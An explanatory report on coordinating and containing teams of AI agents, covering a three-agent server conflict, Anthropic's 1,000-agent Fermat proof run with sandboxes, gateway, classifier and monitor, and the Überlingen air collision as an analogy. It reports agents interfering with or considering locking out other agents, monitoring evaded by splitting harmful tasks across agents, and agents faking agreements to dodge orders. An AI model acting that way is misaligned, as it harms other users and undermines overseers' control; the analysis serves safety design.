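Anthropic did not test remedies for the conflict over the server, so the table and the rest of this section are reasoning from the experiment's design, not findings. They compare an orchestrator that serves all three owners, a rule that only one agent owns the backend at a time, and separate accounts with limited access rights.

| Harm | Would an orchestrator prevent it? | Would an ownership rule? | Would separate access rights? |
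|---|---|---|---|
| Three rival migrations begin | Yes, if all three orders go through it | Yes, if every agent checks for an owner first | No |
| One agent replaces another's live version | Yes, if nobody else can change the live version | Yes, if every agent obeys | Yes, if only one account can change it |
| One agent shuts down another's programs or locks it out | Yes, if agents can't reach the machine directly | Yes, if every agent obeys | Yes |
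| Agents together use up the machine's capacity | Yes, if it schedules all the work | No | Only with a quota for each account |

An orchestrator could compare the three orders and report the conflict before any work began. The owners would not need to know about one another, but they would all have to use the same orchestrator, and someone would need the authority to require this. If each owner ran a separate one, the three orchestrators would still issue conflicting orders on the same server.

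An orchestrator also can't work out from the orders alone which owner should prevail. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, four users' agents had to merge code before a deadline that didn't leave time to merge all of it. A lead helped, but Opus 5 agents did about as well without one once they all knew the release manager's order of priority. The three owners of the backend had no such manager, so an orchestrator could only ask or guess until somebody with authority over the backend chose a language.

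Under an ownership rule, the first agent to start would record its claim in an agreed place on the server, and any later agent would stop and report the claim to its own owner. The owners again would not need to know each other, as long as every agent knew where to look. Claims would need to expire, or an agent that crashed would block the backend permanently. The rule would favour the owner whose agent started first, even if another owner had a better reason. If the claim were only a note in a file, the rule would depend on each agent obeying it, and an agent that already took the others for saboteurs might treat the claim as another obstacle.

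The shared system can enforce such a rule. In a third setting, Paliskara and colleagues had agents fill a shared food order or booking, and the agents often completed it before reading a message with another user's request. The researchers reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. When only a lead agent could check out, they honoured it in 47%. A server could similarly block an agent from replacing the backend while another agent's claim was in force.

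Separate access rights would work however the models behaved, because the operating system would block one agent from stopping another's programs. The server's operator would have to set up these rights, but would not need to know what the owners want or how many agents will arrive, as long as every new account starts without power over the others. In the run where a Mythos Preview agent considered removing its rivals' access, it had administrator rights, so the operating system would have allowed it.

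In Paliskara and colleagues' experiment with the computing budget, every agent had such power, because the software let any agent stop any user's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back others' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an operator who looked only at total output might see no reason to remove the power.

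Even with access rights, someone would have to decide which accounts may replace the live backend. If all three could, the agents could keep overwriting one another's versions. If only one could, the other two agents would fail at their task, but each could tell its owner that it lacked permission, and the owner could then ask the server's operator who had it.

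## A thousand agents under one lead and a shared gateway

The three agents on the shared server could wreck one another's work because each had access to the machine that held it. In a later experiment, Anthropic put each of 1,000 agents in its own sandbox and let it reach the rest of the team only through a gateway. The agents, one lead and 999 helpers, all ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Their task was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that they took 28.7 hours. The lead assigned the work, while other components, which had no part in planning the proof, limited what the agents could do.

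### The task and the tools

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, but proofs written for mathematicians skip steps that a computer needs. To formalise the theorem, somebody has to write out every step in a language such as Lean.

Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones leading to it. The team also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof) that Claude had proved in an earlier formalisation. Anthropic instructed the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about unclear tasks. It gave no other guidance on how to organise the work, although software reminded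 the lead 19 times how much time was left.

The tools supported a simple routine:

1. Claim a task in a shared database, where agents also kept notes and logged finished work.
2. Write a proof in a separate branch, the agent's own copy of the project's files.
3. Build and check the proof with Lean inside the sandbox.
4. Open a merge request, which is a request to add the branch's changes to the main version, where a grader checks the proof.

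Separate sandboxes were also necessary in practice. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

### Prove2Me's graph as a set of rules

Claude agents had already formalised the theorem once, between 7 and 17 August 2026, in a run that Anthropic published in September. That team had dozens of agents and no lead. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, an open platform for formalising mathematics, whose workings Chen, Lu and colleagues describe in *Prove2Me* (2026).

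Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller statements its proof relies on. Suppose theorem T follows from lemmas P and Q, which nobody has proved yet. An agent can submit a "proof-sketch", a proof of T that takes P and Q as given. Once Lean has checked the sketch, other agents can work on P or Q without downloading T. If one agent proves P and another proves Q, the platform marks T as proved. If Q turns out to be false, an agent can submit a proof of its negation, and somebody has to find another way to prove T. In a different project on the platform, one agent disproved a lemma that a second agent had relied on. The second agent then supplied a missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

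The graph worked as a set of rules about which work was available and which results counted:

- Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so an agent's target cannot change while the agent is working on it.
- A proof counts only if it proves exactly the posted statement, without gaps or new axioms.
- A theorem counts as proved only when everything it relies on is proved.

An agent looking for work could query the graph for unproved statements that were ready, without a lead choosing one for it. This resembles a choreography, in that all participants followed a shared description and none directed the others. But the rules covered results, not the order of messages, and a central server enforced them by compiling every submission. The rules also didn't reserve a statement for one agent, and Prove2Me accepts several proofs of one theorem, so two agents could spend a day on the same lemma.

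Other problems needed the agents' judgement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, which caught several false statements early. On the fourth day, an agent reviewed a lemma that a colleague had expected to take days and found that the proof needed a theorem the project had estimated would take months. No rule in the graph could have revealed that mistake, because a wrong estimate doesn't make a proof invalid.

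A researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the run only loosely, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". People wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean code, which stated the goal.

### A lead in place of the graph

The November experiment removed both Prove2Me and the researcher. The figures for its tokens and lines come from Martin and colleagues' ratios of one-third and one-seventh.

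| | Run published in September | Run published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | An internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Basis for choosing tasks | The graph, with occasional priorities from a researcher | The lead's assignments and claims in the database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
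| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 1.9 million |

This comparison doesn't show that a lead coordinates better than a graph. The second team had a newer model, many more agents and 47 ready-made lemmas. Its 59 milestones also gave it an outline, which the first team mostly had to write for itself. The second team finished about nine times as fast, but its 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours, or 28,700 agent-hours in total. To use as many in 11 days, the first team would have needed about 109 agents working nonstop.

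Chen and colleagues had argued against having many agents merge their work into one main version. Changing a Lean file forces the computer to recompile everything that depends on it, and in earlier projects the queue of merge requests became the bottleneck. One of those projects used 30,000 agents to formalise a textbook of 130,000 lines, at an estimated cost of $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalised a textbook of 151,000 lines, but with newer models and a different book. Chen and colleagues accept that their cases can't separate the platform's effect from the models'. The November team went back to a single main version and still finished in little more than a day.

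The two runs do show that quite different methods of coordination can produce the same proof. Both gave agents tasks with definite scope and outputs. Anthropic had observed in August that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Lean also checked the proofs in both runs, so the standard of proof stayed the same when a lead replaced the graph for choosing the next lemma.

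### What each component did

Anthropic also separated the planning of work from the limits on what agents could do. The table lists the main components of the November experiment.

| Component | What it did | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | Divided the problem and assigned the parts | Nothing by itself, because helpers could ignore its instructions |
| Database | Recorded tasks, claims, notes and finished work | Clashes between simultaneous entries, but not duplicate work |
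| Lean and the grader | Checked submitted proofs | A faulty proof counting as finished |
| Sandboxes | Gave each agent its own virtual machine without internet access | Direct access to the internet or another agent's machine |
| Gateway | Carried requests to the model, the code repository and the database | Requests to anywhere else |
| Action classifier | Checked every shell command and file edit before it ran | Actions it recognised as harmful |
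| Offline monitor | Reviewed the team's actions afterwards | Nothing at the time, though people could act on its reports |

The lead and the database coordinated the team. The last four components kept it contained, which required no information about which lemma an agent should prove next.

Martin and colleagues hold that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents, and the layers have different weaknesses. A sandbox without internet access blocks an upload whatever the agent's reason, but it can't distinguish a useful file edit from a destructive one inside the sandbox. The classifier can, but it can also be wrong. It may have particular trouble with a harmful plan that several agents divide among themselves, since each command can look innocent. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites a real case, GTG-1002, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone deliberately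 split harmful tasks across a system of agents. The ban on internet access doesn't have this weakness, because it works without anyone recognising the plan.

The sandboxes and the gateway enforce the safety property "no agent contacts a computer outside the experiment". The guarantee depends on the gateway forwarding only the permitted kinds of request, and on agents being unable to break out of their virtual machines through a software flaw. It doesn't depend on the quality of the lead's plan. The completed proof is good evidence that the team could coordinate, but it doesn't show how well these barriers would withstand an agent that tried hard to escape.

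### If the lead, a helper or the gateway fails

The design makes it possible to work out what would stay protected if one part failed. These are inferences, not events from the run.

Suppose the lead mistakenly splits a milestone into two lemmas, one of them false. Helpers may waste hours trying to prove it, and if nobody corrects the plan, the team may never finish. But Lean will not accept a proof of the false lemma, so the mistake can violate liveness but not the safety property "no faulty proof counts as finished". If the lead orders a helper to download a proof from the internet, the helper can't, because its sandbox has no connection. The lead worked in a sandbox too, and it had authority over the helpers only because they were instructed to follow it. A lead that held payment credentials or could change the sandboxes would be far more dangerous, because its errors could do harm beyond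 a bad plan.

A helper that ignores the lead might work on a lemma that another agent has already claimed. This wastes effort, but a correct proof is valid even if the helper disobeyed the lead, and the sandbox and classifier still limit the helper's actions. The database is more exposed, because a helper could claim 50 lemmas and finish none, or record a lemma as proved when it isn't. Other agents would discover the false record when they tried to use the missing proof, but only after losing time. If all agents can write to the same tables, a helper might also delete the others' notes. Lean doesn't prevent this, so the database needs its own access rules and backups.

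The gateway can fail in two ways. If it crashes, all 1,000 agents stop, since their requests to the model, the repository and the database all go through it. The proof is delayed, but nothing leaves the sandboxes. If a faulty setting makes the gateway forward requests to any address, the agents may keep working as usual, but the sandboxes no longer isolate them. The classifier then becomes the main barrier to a harmful upload, and the monitor can report one only after it has happened. Lean would still reject faulty proofs, but it doesn't control where agents send files.

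The component that coordinates a team therefore need not be the one that keeps it safe. Anthropic could have replaced the lead with Prove2Me's graph and kept the same sandboxes, gateway, classifier and monitor. A better lead, meanwhile, would not have fixed a faulty gateway. In this experiment, most of the protection came from central control of the agents' access rather than of their plan.

### One owner and a task that software can check

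Anthropic owned every agent, machine and account in the experiment, so it could put all of them behind one gateway without anyone else's consent. A shop can't sandbox a stranger's agent, but it can restrict what that agent does on the shop's own system. Anthropic's agents also shared one goal. Paliskara and colleagues found that in all four of their settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

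All the agents also ran on the same Claude model. A team with models from several companies might follow the lead less reliably, or it might catch mistakes that copies of one model would all make. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

Mathematics also has an unusually good checker in Lean. In the cheating experiments, a faulty test rejected honest code and accepted code written to fool it. Lean is much harder to fool, but Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, that let a bogus proof pass. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.34.0-rc1. The bug is no reason to doubt the September proof, which two independent checkers also examined, but it shows why a second checker is useful.

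Even a perfect checker only confirms that a proof matches its formal statement, which may leave out a condition or mean something other than its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the intended mathematics. In Prove2Me, people therefore check a project's main goal, definitions and milestones before agents start. Agents can then add any intermediate lemmas they like, because an irrelevant lemma can't make a false goal pass. In the November experiment, Anthropic supplied the 60 statements, so the agents didn't have to define their own goals. Most work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can prove that a negotiated contract is fair or that a patient needed the appointment an agent booked.

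The ban on internet access also suited this task better than most, because everything the agents needed was in their sandboxes or behind the gateway. An agent that books travel has to contact airlines and pay them, and any of those connections could carry a mistaken payment or a leaked document. The gateway would then have to distinguish safe requests from harmful ones by their content alone, which is much harder than blocking all outside traffic.

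### When nobody owns the environment

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that safety depends on the environment agents share as well as on the agents themselves. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a catch. If the ten face no consequences, fewer captains may turn back next time. Similarly, an AI agent that acts responsibly could lose business to one that doesn't.

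Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential and expect safer agents to make a safer environment. But they point out that well-behaved agents can produce bad results together, and that no open environment will contain only well-behaved agents. They therefore want as much investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in training individual models.

The Fermat experiment supports part of this argument, because its limits on access applied to every agent however it behaved. It is less relevant to the fishing boats, which compete with each other, because the Fermat agents were not rivals and none stood to gain by ignoring a rule that the others kept. The market experiment is a closer match, since fines reduced collusion and a written rule against it had little effect. A harbour could do something similar by refusing any fish caught after a warning.

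A well-designed environment doesn't make training less important, either. In the cheating experiments, models behaved very differently from one another in the same environment. Fixed limits stop only the kinds of harm their designer thought of, and an agent's own restraint may be the last protection against the rest.

Bariach and Law compare the situation of AI agents to Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people live in constant conflict because no common power restrains them. Hobbes's solution was for everyone to give up some freedom to a sovereign. Anthropic had that kind of power over its 1,000 agents because it owned everything they used. Agents from different companies have no common owner, so either their owners must agree on someone to set and enforce limits, or each bank, shop and server must enforce its own.

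## The Überlingen collision, where a controller and a protocol gave opposite orders

The gateway and the action classifier around the Fermat team could only allow or refuse an agent's actions, and a refusal from either one blocked the action. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so avoiding a collision takes a definite order such as "climb" or "descend", and two sources of orders can contradict each other. This happened on the night of 1 July 2002 near Überlingen, a German town by Lake Constance. A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft that had a crew of two, and all 71 people died.

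A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart by assigning them routes and heights. As a last resort in case that failed, both aircraft also carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, whose units communicate directly between aircraft. The arrangement therefore combined central control with a protocol between peers.

### How two TCAS units choose opposite directions

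A TCAS unit tracks the distance and height of nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that reply automatically. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest. At cruising height, it issues a traffic advisory, a warning, when 48 seconds remain, and a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, when 35 seconds remain.

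The two units must not send both aircraft the same way. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, explains in *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) how they avoid this:

1. The first unit to detect the threat chooses a direction from the positions and movements of the aircraft.
2. Once a second, it sends the other unit a message that rules out the same direction. If it has chosen "climb", the other unit may only choose "descend".
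3. When the second unit detects the threat, it checks for such a message, chooses the direction still open to it, and sends a matching message back.
4. If both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one whose transponder has the higher address reverses its choice.

Neither unit controls the other, and the address is used only to break ties. Because the Boeing was about 50 feet lower at Überlingen, its unit advised a descent and the Tupolev's advised a climb, so that their paths would not cross.

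The protocol ensures that the two crews receive opposite advice, but it cannot ensure that they follow it, because TCAS does not fly the aircraft. The pilots have to switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, so the units' plan depends on both crews obeying.

### The last 50 seconds

Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the events from flight recorders, radar and the Tupolev's TCAS memory. The times below are in UTC and come from their *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft were initially flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles.

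| Time | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Begins an order to the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | The pilot in command calls for a descent before the order ends | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the order | Starts to descend as TCAS advises "climb" | TCAS advises "descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | | Starts to descend |
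| 21:34:59 | | The copilot points out the advice to climb, and the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | Acknowledges it and keeps descending | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS advises a faster descent, and the crew complies |
| 21:35:19 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the descent continues | |
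| 21:35:32 | | Collides with the Boeing at 34,890 feet | Collides with the Tupolev |

### Two sensible orders

The controller saw two aircraft at the same height and told one to descend, which made sense as long as the other stayed level. He gave the order at least a minute too late to keep the prescribed distance between them. Even so, the BFU concluded that his order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the TCAS advisories would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

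The controller and TCAS each gave orders without information about the other's. TCAS works independently of equipment on the ground. It could have sent its advisories to controllers automatically, but nobody had yet activated that link, so the controller depended on a radio report from the crew. The Boeing's copilot had left his seat shortly before the first warning, so one pilot began the descent alone. The controller's second order to the Tupolev then occupied the radio frequency. When the Boeing's crew reported the descent, 23 seconds after the advisory, the controller had turned to another aircraft on a different frequency.

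Radar didn't show the controller the Boeing's descent in time either, because his screen refreshed only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its assigned height, within the normal tolerance. The next image came eight seconds before the collision.

The TCAS units had no way to receive the controller's order. They could detect that the Tupolev was descending, and their software, Version 7, could reverse both advisories if a crew went the wrong way. But it did so only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals would have undermined pilots' trust. One condition was that the aircraft that would now be told to climb had to be more than 100 feet above the other. The two aircraft stayed at nearly the same height as they descended, so they never met this condition. The Boeing's unit instead advised a faster descent, which brought the aircraft closer together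 in height.

### What the rules said about priority

The two crews had no common rule for what to do when a TCAS advisory conflicted with a controller's instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for flying, described TCAS as an aid to pilots and left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority". It also warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but this warning appeared in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Controllers did not have to stop directing an aircraft until its crew reported that they were following TCAS.

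The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicted with a controller's order. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The pilot in command could therefore find support in the manual for either choice. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had published a clear rule in 1998 that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, but the rule did not bind either airline.

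Training had not prepared either crew for conflicting orders. The Tupolev's pilots had no simulator practice with TCAS, and the Boeing crew's simulator exercises did not include an advisory that contradicted a controller.

### What the investigators blamed

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. It also named two underlying causes, contradictory rules about TCAS and poor staffing in Zurich.

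Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other had to handle all of the centre's airspace from two workstations with separate radio frequencies. He tried seven times to phone the airport at Friedrichshafen about a delayed Airbus that was approaching it, but technicians had switched off the main telephone system for planned work, and the backup was faulty.

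The same work had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. The BFU still judged the reduced radar system good enough for safe operation, and did not count the missing visual alert among the causes.

More than two minutes before the collision, controllers in Karlsruhe got an alert that the Zurich controller did not have. They tried eleven times to phone him but couldn't get through. The rules did not allow them to direct aircraft outside their own area without first coordinating with him.

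Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

### A priority rule and a better protocol

International rules now require crews to follow TCAS over the controller. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, from the pilot training site Code7700, notes that this was already American practice and that ICAO has since adopted it.

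The opposite rule, that crews must always obey the controller over TCAS, would have been harder to make safe. If it had applied only to crews given a new order, the Tupolev would still have descended on the controller's order and the Boeing on TCAS advice. To prevent the collision, the rule would also have had to require the Boeing's crew to stay at their assigned height. But then TCAS could not have served its purpose of moving aircraft out of danger when a controller has missed a conflict.

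TCAS has priority only for a short time and a narrow purpose. Warnings about the ground or dangerous wind take precedence over it, and it does not advise descending when the aircraft is close to the ground. Once the danger has passed, TCAS announces "clear of conflict" and the crew returns to the height the controller assigned.

Controllers must also know when a crew is following TCAS instead of their instructions. Under the rules the FAA described in 2011, a controller must not contradict an advisory that a crew has reported, or assume that other aircraft nearby know about the manoeuvre. These duties still depended on the crew's report, although newer TCAS units broadcast their advisories to ground receivers.

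Engineers also changed the protocol. Version 7.1 of TCAS, standardised in June 2008, can recognise when two aircraft are climbing or descending together because one has not followed its advisory, and reverse the advisories. The FAA attributes the change to Überlingen and to a 2001 near miss in Japan, where a crew had also manoeuvred against TCAS. An early form of the fix existed before the collision, and in Eurocontrol's simulation it would have reversed the advisories in time, provided the Boeing's crew had obeyed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) dates the proposal for a revised version, CP112E, to 2004.

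Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "level off". Some pilots had misunderstood the old instruction and climbed or descended faster.

### A lead agent and a protocol in conflict

AI agents could fail in the same way. Suppose agents A and B each manage one copy of a customer database. Both copies need a restart, but one must always stay online. The agents use a protocol to decide who goes first, and they agree on B. At the same moment, a lead agent that doesn't know about this agreement orders A to restart. A obeys the lead, B follows the protocol, and both copies go offline at once. If both agents had followed the lead, or both had followed the protocol, one copy would have stayed online.

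A priority rule could put the adapters' agreement first until B is back online, so that A's adapter refuses the lead's order. The rule could instead put the lead's order first, but it would have to bind both agents. The lead would need to cancel B's restart and receive confirmation from B's adapter before A began.

The lead and the adapters also need to tell each other what they have ordered. Otherwise, the lead might send customers to B's copy just as it goes offline, or the adapters might choose B after the lead has begun restarting A. But these notices can't replace the priority rule, because they take time to arrive, and at Überlingen the controller finished his order in the same second that TCAS issued its advisories.

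Software can enforce such a rule more firmly than TCAS could, because an adapter can withhold the restart command. If the rule were only in A's instructions, A might break it when the lead repeated an order, much as the controller's second order strengthened the Tupolev crew's decision to descend.

The protocol should also allow for an agent that disobeys, as Version 7.1 does. B's adapter could check that A is still online just before restarting. This would catch many mistakes, though A might still go offline a moment later. B's priority, like a claim on the shared server, would need to expire in case B crashed.

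### Where the comparison stops

TCAS solves a much smaller problem than most teams of agents face. The Überlingen collision involved only two aircraft, and each had to climb or descend. With several aircraft, TCAS looks for one manoeuvre that avoids them all, but the FAA acknowledges that this manoeuvre may not provide the full safety margin from each. Agents that write code or negotiate contracts have far more possible actions, and many have no obvious opposite for another agent to take.

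TCAS units also follow a common standard, and developers tested the logic in millions of simulations before airlines relied on it. According to the FAA's safety studies, aircraft with TCAS have less than a tenth as many near collisions as they would without it, even though the system causes a few itself. Nobody has comparable evidence for a language-model agent whose behaviour can change with a new prompt.

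Most importantly, neither crew could gain from a collision. The Tupolev's crew disobeyed TCAS because they trusted the controller. TCAS also relies on honest data, since it accepts the height that another aircraft reports, and it offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. AI agents with competing owners may have reasons to lie. If a protocol always took priority over a lead agent, an agent could escape an unwelcome order by inventing an agreement with a peer. To prevent this, its adapter would need proof of the agreement, such as a record signed by the peer's adapter, before refusing the order. Even this would fail if the two agents' owners had conspired to create the agreement.
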